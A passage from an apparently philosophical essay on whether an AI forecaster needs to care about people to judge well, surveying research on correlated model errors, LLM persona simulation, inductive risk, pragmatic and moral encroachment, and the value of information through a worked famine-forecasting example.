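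Using models from different families helps less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired 15 models and read their verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing across families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. If two models each accept a proportion p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept p² + ρp(1 − p) of the false claims. With p at 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering p to 15% instead reduces them to 6.8%, so a modest gain in accuracy can reduce shared errors more than a modest gain in diversity.

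*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no sign that models with a shared pre-training lineage had more correlated errors than other pairs. This fits poorly with the company effect that Kim and colleagues found, although that effect was fairly small. Both results are compatible with a cause of correlated errors that nearly all models share, such as overlapping training text.

Voting doesn't remove errors that the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, though some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. Shared errors may also partly explain why FutureEval's team of all 274 bots scored much worse than its best ten. Voting works better on open-ended problems where right answers match and wrong ones vary,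 according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026).

An AI forecast can still add to what people already know. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that their system did slightly worse than prediction markets on 1,610 questions, but that combining the two beat the market alone. The system's errors must therefore have been partly independent of the traders'. The system runs several forecasting agents and has a supervisor model compare their reasoning. When the supervisor only weighed up the forecasts, it did worse than a plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. It did better when it searched for facts that could settle the disagreements.

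None of these calculations refers to what a market collapse would do to anyone. To weigh reports correctly, a forecaster needs to know where each one's figures came from and how often the shared sources are wrong. Concern for the people in the district might prompt an analyst to check this, but it might also lead her to treat the same alarming figure in four places as four independent warnings.

### What breadth consists of

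A forecaster can count its sources correctly and still misread all of them because it never considers the right explanation. Breadth of perspective covers three separable abilities: considering many hypotheses, combining different models of a problem, and representing how a situation looks to someone else.

If grain prices double, the harvest may have failed, fighters may have closed a road, traders may be hoarding, or the currency may have fallen. A forecaster needs to give each explanation some probability, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

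Combining models means using more than one account of how something works. Suppose a crop model predicts that the harvest will fall by 20%, a price model predicts that it will fall by 50%, and it actually falls by 30%. The models' squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Their average prediction is 35%, which has a squared error of 25. The difference, 225, is the variance of the two predictions, and the same relation holds for any set of predictions. Disagreement between models therefore makes their average prediction more accurate than the models are on average, but adding a very bad model can raise the average error by more than it raises the variance.

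Representing someone else's view means working out what that person knows, wants and fears, and which choices they think they have. This is different from combining several models of the world. A weather service that averages fifty simulations combines models without representing anyone's view, while a diplomat may understand a rival perfectly and still have only one theory of why wars start.

### Open-mindedness and accuracy in people

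*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years. It measured actively open-minded thinking, which is the tendency to judge evidence without undue bias towards one's existing beliefs and to accept that one may be wrong. It also measured need for closure, the wish to reach a conclusion quickly, and whether people were "hedgehogs", who explain politics through one big idea, or "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Philip Tetlock, one of the team, had found earlier that foxes were less prone to overconfidence.

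Open-mindedness was a key predictor of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, political knowledge, time spent on each question and how often people updated their forecasts. This doesn't prove that becoming more open-minded makes someone a better forecaster, because open-minded people may differ in other ways.

The evidence for training and teamwork is stronger because the organisers assigned both at random, and both improved accuracy. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. So part of what open-minded people do seems to be a technique others can learn. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the research team's win over the simple crowd average to training, teams that rewarded rigorous thinking, putting the best forecasters together, and better methods of combining forecasts.

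A person could have all these habits with little concern for the people in the forecast. The better forecasters tended to be competitive and to enjoy intellectual challenges, so the tournament doesn't show that people can forecast well while caring about nothing. It suggests that wanting to forecast well may be enough. But the main predictors didn't include compassion, and any effect it had could have gone unnoticed.

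### Do language models flatten human views?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested the variety of AI models' ideas by giving them open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Answers from different models averaged between 71% and 82% on a measure of similarity in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request score high even when they express different ideas, and that the original study had no human baseline. They found that 80.5% of answers from the models they tested compared time to a river, so the models did favor one idea, but many rarer ideas also appeared. Changing the prompt produced more variety. A model's first suggestions may therefore be a poor guide to how many hypotheses it can consider.

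Other tests measure how much of the range of human opinion a model will express. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models whose answers cover more viewpoints tend to score lower on political neutrality, so a bland centrist answer shouldn't count as a broad one. According to *POW* (2025), most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Successive versions of Meta's Llama covered more positions. A refusal is weak evidence about breadth, since a model may represent a view accurately but decline to argue for it.

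The most direct tests prompt a model to answer as a particular person would. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of Americans from their answers to 500 questions and ran 19 studies on both the people and the simulations. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

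In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models eight of a person's earlier survey answers and 15 demographic facts. In a survey about economic inequality, the typical model still missed 55% of the real differences between groups. It reproduced 76% of differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. For example, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 main models predicted the reverse. The errors were worst for religion and, in a second survey, ethnic origin. A model's average accuracy didn't show whether it made these errors.

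*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) appears to contradict this, finding that models exaggerate the influence of demographics on attitudes. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but between 60% and 69% of the variation in the models' answers. Both results could be true. If a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone in a group, even a small gap between groups will account for most of the variation that remains. The two studies also used different surveys and prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

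These failures don't show that understanding people's views requires caring about them. Wang and colleagues also fitted a simple regression to other people's answers to the same questions. It reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes, although a regression doesn't care about anyone. It did better than the language models because they lacked data on how members of each group had answered those questions.

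### Would an indifferent mind notice a missing view?

Suppose the famine forecaster has to predict how many people will leave the district for a refugee camp across the border. It should work out how the choice looks to a mother there. She may think the road is more dangerous than staying, or refuse to go without her father. If she has heard a false rumour that the camp is full, the forecaster needs to know what she believes as well as how many places the camp has. A mistake about any of this could make the forecast worse, so a system that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to understand her view correctly. Training could reward even a system with no preferences for doing so. Psychologists call this kind of understanding cognitive empathy, to distinguish it from sharing her feelings.

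The objection is that such a system would represent the people it had been led to consider but wouldn't notice whose view was missing. For example, its reports might come from aid workers who speak to men at the market, when nobody has asked the women who collect water. Someone who cared about everyone in the district might wonder about the women without being prompted, while an indifferent forecaster might consider the set of reports complete and look no further.

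The harm from leaving out a view depends on whether that view would change the forecast. If the women know that a well has run dry, leaving them out makes the migration forecast less accurate, and the error should show up once enough questions are scored. But some people are too old or ill to leave, and their views might not affect how many people cross the border. A system that never considered them could forecast that number perfectly and still miss something that matters morally, and an agency that relied on it might never think to ask who had stayed behind.

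The survey research gives the objection some support. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss the errors about religion and ethnicity that Wang and colleagues found. Models can also make little use of the information they are given. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a person's entire demographic identity in an ordinary prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. But these models weren't built to be indifferent, and many chatbots readily express concern for people, so their failures are weak evidence about what indifference would cause.

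A routine check might reveal many of the missing perspectives that caring would lead a forecaster to look for. Survey researchers compare their samples with a census to find groups that are missing, and a forecaster could compare its sources with a list of everyone in the district whose decisions affect the outcome. People who cared may have invented the check, but a system could run it without sharing their concern. Caring can also leave gaps, since people often worry most about those they already know.

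Researchers could run a better test by removing one group's testimony from a set of reports and seeing which forecasters ask for it. They could compare AI systems trained only for accuracy with systems trained to give weight to people's welfare. They could also compare people who care more about others with people who care less, matched for knowledge and open-mindedness. If the forecasters who cared more found more of the gaps that affected accuracy, and a routine check for gaps didn't eliminate the difference, the objection would be much stronger. If the difference appeared only for views that didn't affect the forecast, caring would matter for choosing the questions but not for answering them accurately. The researchers would also need to guard against overlooking the same people the system does, since, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the viewpoints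 in any such test depend on who proposed them and who judged them relevant.

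## Stakes-sensitivity in belief and in action

A forecaster that has counted its sources correctly and considered every plausible explanation still has to decide when it has enough evidence. Many philosophers of science think how much is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. If they are right, and if making this decision is part of judging well, good judgment needs some sensitivity to stakes.

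### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". He thinks any adequate account of scientific method must include the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

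Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles isn't defective. People would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists required, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

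He considers some more familiar arguments too weak, such as those that appeal to scientists' choice of problems or to their personal biases. Critics can reply that the choice is made before the science begins and that the biases are lapses from good method. His own argument depends on uncertainty, which even a perfect scientist would face, so it should apply to a machine as much as to a person.

Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas attributes the term to Carl Hempel in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*.

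### Working out the threshold

Suppose that releasing a toxic drug would do 999 units of harm and withholding a safe one would do 1. If the probability that the drug is toxic is q, the expected harm is 999q from releasing it and 1 − q from withholding it. Releasing it is better when 999q is less than 1 − q, which is when q is below 0.1%. If the harms are 9 and 1 instead, the threshold is 10%. In general, the threshold is c / (c + d), where c is the harm from withholding a safe drug and d is the harm from releasing a toxic one.

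Now suppose the regulator's credence that the drug is toxic is 1%.

| Costs of the two mistakes | Release if the chance of toxicity is below | Expected cost of releasing at 1% | Expected cost of withholding at 1% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 and 1 | 0.1% | 9.99 | 0.99 | Withhold |
| 9 and 1 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.99 | Release |

The decision changes but the credence doesn't. The harm that a toxic drug would do isn't evidence about whether this drug is toxic.

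The calculation also shows that Rudner's rule is too simple. The threshold depends on the ratio between the harms of the two mistakes, so a grave decision doesn't always call for more certainty. If either mistake would do 1,000 units of harm, the regulator should do whatever is more likely to be right.

Dressel makes a related criticism in *Inductive risk*, that the classic rule considers only errors. His formula covers four outcomes. Someone should act on a hypothesis if its probability is above (a − e) / ((a − e) + (t − m)), where a is the value of avoiding an error, e of making one, t of acting on a truth and m of missing one. Suppose the regulator's correct choices are worth 0, releasing a toxic drug is worth −999 and withholding a safe one is worth −1. The drug must then be at least 99.9% likely to be safe, the same threshold as before. But if releasing a safe drug is worth 110 instead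 of 0, the threshold falls to 90%, and the regulator should release a drug that has a 1% chance of being toxic.

### Assigning probabilities and accepting nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve value judgments. He concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, and that their job is to say how probable each one is, given the evidence.

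Richard Jeffrey imagines a scientist whose tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it probable, but not certain, that the batch contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability might be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, she serves the doctor badly, and if she rejects it, she serves the vet badly. She can't solve the problem by always applying the strictest standard, because that would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. But if she gives the doctor and the vet the probability, each can weigh it against how bad a mistake would be in their own case. Deciding whether to accept a scientific law is even harder, because laws bear on a great many decisions that nobody can list in advance.

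Different agencies can likewise use the famine forecaster's 30%. At that credence, an agency should send food if it thinks missing a famine would be more than about 2.3 times (0.7 divided by 0.3) as bad as sending food needlessly. The forecaster could tell every agency this without a view on how bad a famine would be. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has recommended this kind of conditional advice for earthquake warnings.

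If a forecaster lets the stakes alter its credence, its users may count them twice. Suppose an agency assigns a loss of 97 to missing a famine and a loss of 3 to sending a needless convoy, so it should send food if the chance of famine is above 3%. The evidence supports 1%, but the forecaster reports 5% because famine is so terrible, which the agency's figures already take into account. The agency then sends a convoy at an expected loss of 2.97, when waiting would have had an expected loss of 0.97.

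Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and it would be hard to apply. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his own proposal, but that they didn't make the idea that scientists accept hypotheses any more defensible.

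### Is settling on a probability a kind of acceptance?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who determines that the probability is 1% has accepted a different hypothesis, one about the probability itself. She could be wrong about that too, so she again has to decide whether her evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than hypotheses about vaccines. But if they have to assign a probability to the claim that the probability is 1%, and then another to that assignment, they may never finish. Brown argues in *For Values in Science* that scientists are never certain at any of these levels, so inductive risk never entirely disappears.

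This seems to confuse having a credence with holding a belief about that credence. A person can be afraid of a dog without first concluding that she is afraid of it. Likewise, a forecaster can have a credence of 1% and act on it without holding any belief about that credence.

A forecaster may still doubt that 1% is the right figure, but it can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose one model of the drug implies a 0.5% chance that it is toxic, another implies 1.5%, and the forecaster finds them equally plausible. Its credence should then be 1%, without accepting either model. If it is unsure how much weight each model deserves, it can average over the possible weights too. For a single choice between releasing and withholding the drug, only the final average matters. The difference between the models' estimates also matters if the regulator could wait for more evidence, since another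 test might show which model is right.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, give a more practical reply. In a well-run study, they say, researchers can put fairly precise bounds on the chance of random error, and the layers of probability stop at a reasonable point. Systematic errors, such as a badly calibrated instrument, need different remedies, including control groups, blinding and replication. These replies don't cover sources of error that nobody has thought of, but nobody can weigh the consequences of an unknown error either, so it is hard to see how value judgments would help.

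### Believing and acting

In the early 1960s, the philosopher Isaac Levi also defended the neutrality of science. Unlike Jeffrey, he thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but he distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. A toxicologist might believe that a drug is safe and still advise against releasing it, because the small remaining chance of harm is too great a risk for patients. Her advice depends on what would happen to patients, but her belief may depend only on her wish to find the truth and avoid error.

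Someone with that wish still has to decide how cautious to be. Demanding more evidence helps her avoid falsehoods, but if she demands too much she will believe hardly anything. Levi thought that a researcher's significance level, the risk of a false alarm she will tolerate when there is no real effect, roughly measures this caution. On his view, the level can reflect the goals of inquiry without reflecting anyone's welfare.

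Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal no more than about once in 3.5 million times, even though a false discovery in their field is unlikely to harm anyone. Psychologists commonly use a threshold of one in 20. Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute such differences to typical sample sizes and to how many of the hypotheses a field tests are likely to be true. They also point out that social scientists use the same 5% threshold whether a hypothesis appeals to liberals or conservatives, and that a shared standard lets researchers compare studies.

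A common standard could still have values built into it. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) considers people who apply a convention without thinking about it, or who rely on an instrument or algorithm they don't understand. These people don't seem to make any value judgments, but he suggests that the relevant values may belong to institutions or to people who made choices in the past. A laboratory's 5% significance level might therefore reflect a judgment about how bad different errors would be, even if no one now working there has ever made that judgment.

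Levi's scientist also cares about something, since she wants true beliefs. His distinction shows how she could decide what to believe without caring about patients, but not how a system with no preferences at all would decide when to stop looking for evidence.

### Choices made while gathering evidence

Douglas extended the argument to decisions that scientists make before they evaluate a hypothesis. Her examples come from experiments that test whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers must choose a significance level. If they make it stricter, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. They can reduce both kinds of error only by improving the experiment. False alarms may lead to needless regulation, while missed effects may harm public health.

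Researchers also have to describe their data, and a pathologist may find it hard to tell whether a tissue sample is cancerous. Suppose that 20 of 100 exposed rats clearly have tumours and another ten are borderline, while 15 of 100 unexposed rats have tumours and none are borderline. If the pathologist counts every borderline case as cancer, the comparison is 30 against 15, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.01. If she counts none of them, the comparison is 20 against 15 and the p-value is about 0.35. Her decisions about the ten borderline cases therefore determine whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

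Researchers then have to interpret the results. They might assume that dioxins are harmless below some dose, or that any dose adds some risk. If the experiments are too small to show which is true, the assumption they choose may determine how strictly a government regulates dioxins.

This makes it harder to leave the weighing of errors to someone else. A regulator who receives a probability can combine it with her own view of how bad each error would be, but she can't see how the pathologist treated each slide. Brown argues that these choices are too numerous and complex for scientists to pass them all on to decision-makers.

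In Douglas's account, values help determine which errors to risk when the evidence leaves the matter open. She does not think they count as evidence, and she agrees with Hempel that disliking a conclusion is no reason to think it false.

Her argument also depends on a moral premise. In Brown's reconstruction, scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, so they ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes. This concerns what scientists owe to other people and doesn't show that considering consequences would make their conclusions more accurate. If an AI system has no moral responsibilities, the argument doesn't apply to it directly, but it still applies to the people who build the system and use its answers.

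Some philosophers accept the moral concern but think individual scientists are the wrong people to act on it. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* points out that a scientist who did so would have to frame decisions for society and assess the full range of their consequences, which a pathologist who looks at slides all day is not well placed to do.

### An ideal reasoner and a limited one

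Jeffrey's reply seems to work for a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, because such a reasoner could avoid Douglas's problem. It could give a borderline slide a 50% chance of being cancerous, instead of classifying it as cancerous or healthy, and carry that uncertainty through every later calculation. It wouldn't need to set a significance level or choose between the two accounts of low doses. Its final credence would take all these possibilities into account, and the regulator could then weigh the consequences herself.

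Dressel reaches a slightly different conclusion by imagining a perfect scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. He says this scientist can always choose a method without considering ethical values, but sometimes shouldn't. If two methods are equally good for science and one is better for people, choosing between them at random would be wrong. He thinks such ties are more common than they seem, because scarce evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 40%.

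Suppose two equally good models give a 20% and a 40% chance of famine. A forecaster that can run both should report 30%, so it has no tie to break. If it can run only one, it has to choose. Relative to a credence of 30%, reporting either 20% or 40% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty, so neither choice is more accurate. Concern for people might favour the model that gives the earlier warning, and would then determine the direction of an error that the forecaster couldn't avoid by running only one model.

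In *Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that people accept or reject the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis, including the starting credences and the assumptions about how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. Value judgments could therefore influence which probability models they use. His argument is more convincing for a scientist who must pick one model than for a reasoner that can average over all of them, though no real system can do that. *Individual values and inductive risk* draws on theories of how to model rational belief to defend the use of Bayesian models of belief against such criticisms.

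A system with limited computing power has a more direct need for information about stakes. Suppose it saves effort by rounding any probability below 0.5% to zero, and a careful calculation would have given a 0.4% chance that a drug is toxic. The rounding adds only 0.000016 to the system's expected Brier penalty. It does no harm if the regulator using the estimate withholds drugs only when the chance of toxicity is above 10%. But a regulator with a threshold of 0.1% would wrongly release the drug, with an expected loss of about 4 instead of the loss of about 1 from withholding it.

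A limited reasoner has good reason to consider stakes even when it is only forming beliefs, because it needs to know where a small error would matter. The stakes affect how precisely it should estimate a probability, but they don't make the probability higher or lower. It could learn the stakes from its users, or it could calculate everything precisely enough for the user who needs the most precision, which would take more computing power. A superintelligence would have more computing power, but not an unlimited amount.

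Limits on communication have a similar effect. Brown argues that advice becomes less useful as scientists hedge it more, and that how much they should hedge depends partly on social values. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they have to report their results. For example, if an agency asked the famine forecaster to place a district in one of the IPC's five phases, the forecaster couldn't answer 30%. It would have to choose a cutoff, and the best cutoff would depend on what the agency would do next.

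Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, say that inquiry involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. That may well be true, since the threshold formula doesn't determine how much a death should count. But a forecaster doesn't need to decide that itself if someone else can.

### Does knowledge depend on the stakes?

Some philosophers think that stakes also affect whether a person knows something. They call this pragmatic encroachment, because practical matters encroach on what might seem a question about evidence.

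The best-known examples are the bank cases, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992 and Jason Stanley developed in 2005. In Stanley's version, Hannah and her wife Sarah plan to deposit their pay on a Friday afternoon, but as they drive past the bank they see long queues. Hannah suggests coming back the next day, because she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In the low-stakes case, it doesn't matter when they deposit the money, and it seems natural to say that Hannah knows the bank will be open. In the high-stakes case, they have a bill to pay and almost nothing in their account, and Sarah points out that banks sometimes change their hours. Now it seems natural for Hannah to say that she doesn't know, although her memory is as good as in the low-stakes case.

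One argument for pragmatic encroachment links knowledge to action. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open, she can reasonably act as if it will be. In the high-stakes case she can't reasonably do that, so she doesn't know. According to Uygun Tunç and Tunç, pragmatic encroachment is also meant to solve a problem for people who think knowledge doesn't require certainty. These people have to say how much justification is enough, and the stakes could set the level. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that the exact cutoff would still be arbitrary. If a scientist raises a significance level from 5% to 9% for ethical reasons, those reasons don't explain why a result at 8.99% should count as knowledge and one at 9.01% shouldn't.

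We can use the threshold calculation to explain what Hannah should do without appealing to what she knows. Suppose her credence that the bank will be open on Saturday is 95%, and queueing now would lose her 1 unit of utility. If finding the bank closed would lose her 2 units, coming back on Saturday has an expected loss of 0.1 and she should go home. If it would lose her 100, the expected loss is 5 and she should queue, even though her credence is the same. Someone who believes in pragmatic encroachment can accept this and add that in the low-stakes case, but not the high-stakes one, she knows the bank will be open.

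It is less clear whose stakes matter when the thinker is a machine. On Stanley's view, the stakes that matter are those of the person who holds the belief. A predictor with no preferences has nothing at stake, so it might count as knowing something when a frightened person with the same evidence would not. That would be strange, but it wouldn't affect the quality of the predictor's forecasts.

### What the experiments found

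The bank cases rely on what seems natural to say, and researchers have tested whether most people agree. Several early experiments found that raising the stakes had little or no effect on whether people said someone knew something.

In 2012, Ángel Pinillos asked participants how many times a student called Peter would have to proofread an essay before he knew it had no typing errors. The median answer was two if little depended on the essay and five if a lot did. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer later argued that these answers showed how much checking people thought Peter ought to do. They found a similar effect when they replaced "knows" with other verbs, so the effect may have little to do with knowledge in particular.

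David Rose and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in 2019 as *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*. They gave versions of the bank case to people in more than a dozen countries and found little evidence that higher stakes made them less willing to attribute knowledge. This is evidence against the claim that ordinary people everywhere share Stanley's intuition. But in 2021 Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou found that people were more likely to take back a claim to know something after the stakes had risen.

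The results seem to depend heavily on the question people are asked. People want more checking when a mistake would be worse, as they should according to the threshold calculation. But they don't reliably say that someone with the same evidence knows less when the stakes are higher. Even if they did, the experiments would show how people use the word "know", and knowledge itself might still not depend on stakes.

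### Moral encroachment

Moral encroachment is the related view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Philosophers often discuss a 1995 incident involving the historian John Hope Franklin. The evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and so were most of the club's attendants.

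Defenders of moral encroachment may say that even if 98% of the Black men in the building were attendants, that wouldn't be enough evidence for the woman to believe that Franklin was one, because a mistake would wrong him. They could still accept equally strong statistics as grounds for a belief about furniture.

One reply is that the woman's action wronged Franklin. Even with a credence of 98% that he worked there, she could have asked him politely, since asking would have taken little effort and giving an order risked a serious insult. Rima Basu and some other philosophers think this reply misses part of the wrong, because a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. Sarah Moss extends moral encroachment to credences, so replacing beliefs with probabilities doesn't avoid the issue.

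If moral considerations required the woman to lower her credence from 98% to 60%, her expected Brier penalty would rise by 0.38², or about 0.14. Over many such cases, her credences would be badly calibrated. A defender could say that the credence should stay at 98% but lacks some kind of justification, or that accuracy should sometimes give way to fairness. Both positions are coherent, but neither implies that a forecaster needs to respond to moral stakes to be accurate.

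Another, simpler criticism of the woman is that 98% may have been the wrong credence for Franklin. He was hosting a formal dinner, so his clothes and the people around him were probably good evidence that he was not an attendant. Someone worried about insulting him might have noticed this, but so might someone who only wanted to be right.

### Representing stakes, using them and being moved by them

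A system can respond to stakes in three ways. It can represent them, for example by predicting that a toxic drug would kill 400 people. It can use someone else's ratings of how bad each outcome is, such as the regulator's 999 and 1. Or it can be moved by the stakes, meaning that its own preference for fewer deaths guides what it does. A system moved in this way cares about outcomes, whether or not it feels anything.

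Rudner's argument requires a system to do more than represent the stakes, since it could predict the 400 deaths exactly and still give them no weight in deciding whether to accept that the drug is safe. But the argument doesn't require the system to care about the deaths. A program that accepted the drug as safe only if the chance of toxicity was below 0.1% would meet his demand for a threshold that reflects the harm. Setting that threshold requires a judgment of how bad the deaths would be, but someone other than the program could have made it.

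Being moved by stakes doesn't guarantee concern for people. A paperclip maximiser would be highly sensitive to the stakes for paperclip production, so it would demand strong evidence before it risked a factory but very little before it risked a village.

If Douglas is right, a system that relies on supplied figures for how bad errors are would have to do more than apply them, because nobody can give it a separate figure for every borderline slide. It would need to work out what the regulator would want in cases she had never considered. That takes an accurate model of her values and a reason to follow it, which training might provide. The system wouldn't have to share her concern for patients. Moral encroachment doesn't require shared concern either, since a mistake could wrong Franklin whether or not the person who made it cared about him.

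Caring about the outcome might make more difference if the system were given the wrong list of harms to weigh. Suppose the regulator lists deaths but forgets blindness, and the system predicts that the drug will kill nobody and blind hundreds. If it weighs only the listed harms, it will recommend releasing the drug. If it cares about the patients, it has a reason to object. An instruction to report any serious harm missing from the list could produce the same warning, as long as the system could recognise which harms people would consider serious. Its estimate of the risk of blindness could be equally accurate in all three cases.

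## Whether inquiry and understanding require caring

So far, people have chosen the famine forecaster's questions. If it chose its own, it could work out how many grains of sorghum are in each sack at the district market, or how often the letter "e" appears in last year's aid reports, and be right every time. A system that cared about nothing might have no reason to investigate famine instead.

One argument that good inquiry requires caring starts from the limits on any real thinker's time and computing power. There are endlessly many truths, so the thinker must ignore almost all of them and rank the questions it could pursue. Evidence can show which answers are probably true, but not which are worth having, so the ranking must come from values. A thinker with no values would have no ranking and couldn't inquire well.

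The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended much of this in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argued that scientists aim for significant truths rather than truth as such, because most truths aren't worth knowing. Some significant truths are useful, and others satisfy people's curiosity. He compared science to map-making, because even when a map is perfectly accurate, what its maker includes depends on what people want to do with it. Kitcher also doubted that any questions, even those about the most fundamental laws, are significant independently of people's interests.

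The premises are hard to dispute, but they don't establish whose values the ranking has to reflect. Kitcher wanted research priorities to match what citizens would choose if they were well informed about one another's needs and what science could achieve. A chemist could do excellent work on a question chosen this way with little interest in why the public wanted the answer.

### What an answer is worth

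Decision theorists rank questions by the value of information, which is how much someone can expect an answer to improve a decision.

Suppose the aid agency assigns a loss of 100 to missing a famine and 30 to sending a needless convoy. If the chance of famine is 30%, the expected loss is 30 from waiting and 21 from sending food, so the agency should send food. But it could first pay for a household survey that has an 80% chance of giving a warning if famine is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. A warning would raise the forecaster's credence to 63%, and the agency should send food. Without a warning, the credence would fall to 10%, and the agency should wait. Under this plan, the agency has a 14% chance of sending a needless convoy and a 6% chance of missing a famine, for an expected loss of 4.2 + 6 = 10.2. The survey reduces the expected loss from 21 to 10.2, so the agency should pay for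 it if it costs less than 10.8.

Greater concern doesn't always justify more inquiry. If the agency assigned a loss of 1,000 to missing a famine, it should send food whenever the chance of famine was above about 3%. It would send food even if the survey gave no warning, so the survey would be worth nothing.

Nobody could calculate what the survey is worth without the agency's figures for the two losses, so the argument from selection is right to that extent. But the forecaster can get those figures from the agency, just as it can get figures for the losses that set a threshold for accepting a hypothesis.

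### Borrowing the weights

A score that gives all questions equal weight may lead a forecaster to investigate the wrong one. Suppose the forecaster can do either the household survey or an equally reliable check on whether rainfall will pass 40 millimetres, but not both.

| Question | Credence | Expected Brier penalty before the check | After the check | Improvement | Improvement if famine counts ten times |
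|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 30% | 0.210 | 0.143 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| Rainfall | 55% | 0.248 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The forecaster should check the rainfall to get the best unweighted score, because it is less certain about rainfall than about famine. If the agency multiplies all penalties on the famine question by ten, the household survey becomes more than seven times as valuable as the rainfall check.

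The weight changes where the forecaster should put its effort, but not what it should report. If the weight is w, a forecaster with credence p that reports r expects a penalty of w(r − p)² + wp(1 − p). For any positive w, this is lowest when r equals p.

The weight must not depend on the outcome or on the report. If the agency tried to make the forecaster take famine seriously by multiplying the penalty by ten only when a famine occurred, it would get exaggerated warnings. The expected penalty would be 10p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², so a forecaster with a credence of 30% would do best to report 81%.

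The forecaster can also use the weight on one question to rank smaller ones. It can estimate how much its expected penalty on the famine question would fall if it knew whether a road is open or whether a trader is hoarding grain. So it can find useful questions that nobody at the agency has thought of, provided they are relevant to one the agency asked.

A system that doesn't care about outcomes will find it harder to use other people's priorities to judge the importance of something unrelated to its task. Suppose that while studying food prices, the forecaster finds signs of cholera in a refugee camp, which nobody asked about. It could predict how important the agency would consider this and report it if the predicted importance was high enough. The agency's reactions would show over time whether such predictions were accurate. A caring system would also have to predict what the agency wanted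 to know, unless it relied entirely on its own priorities.

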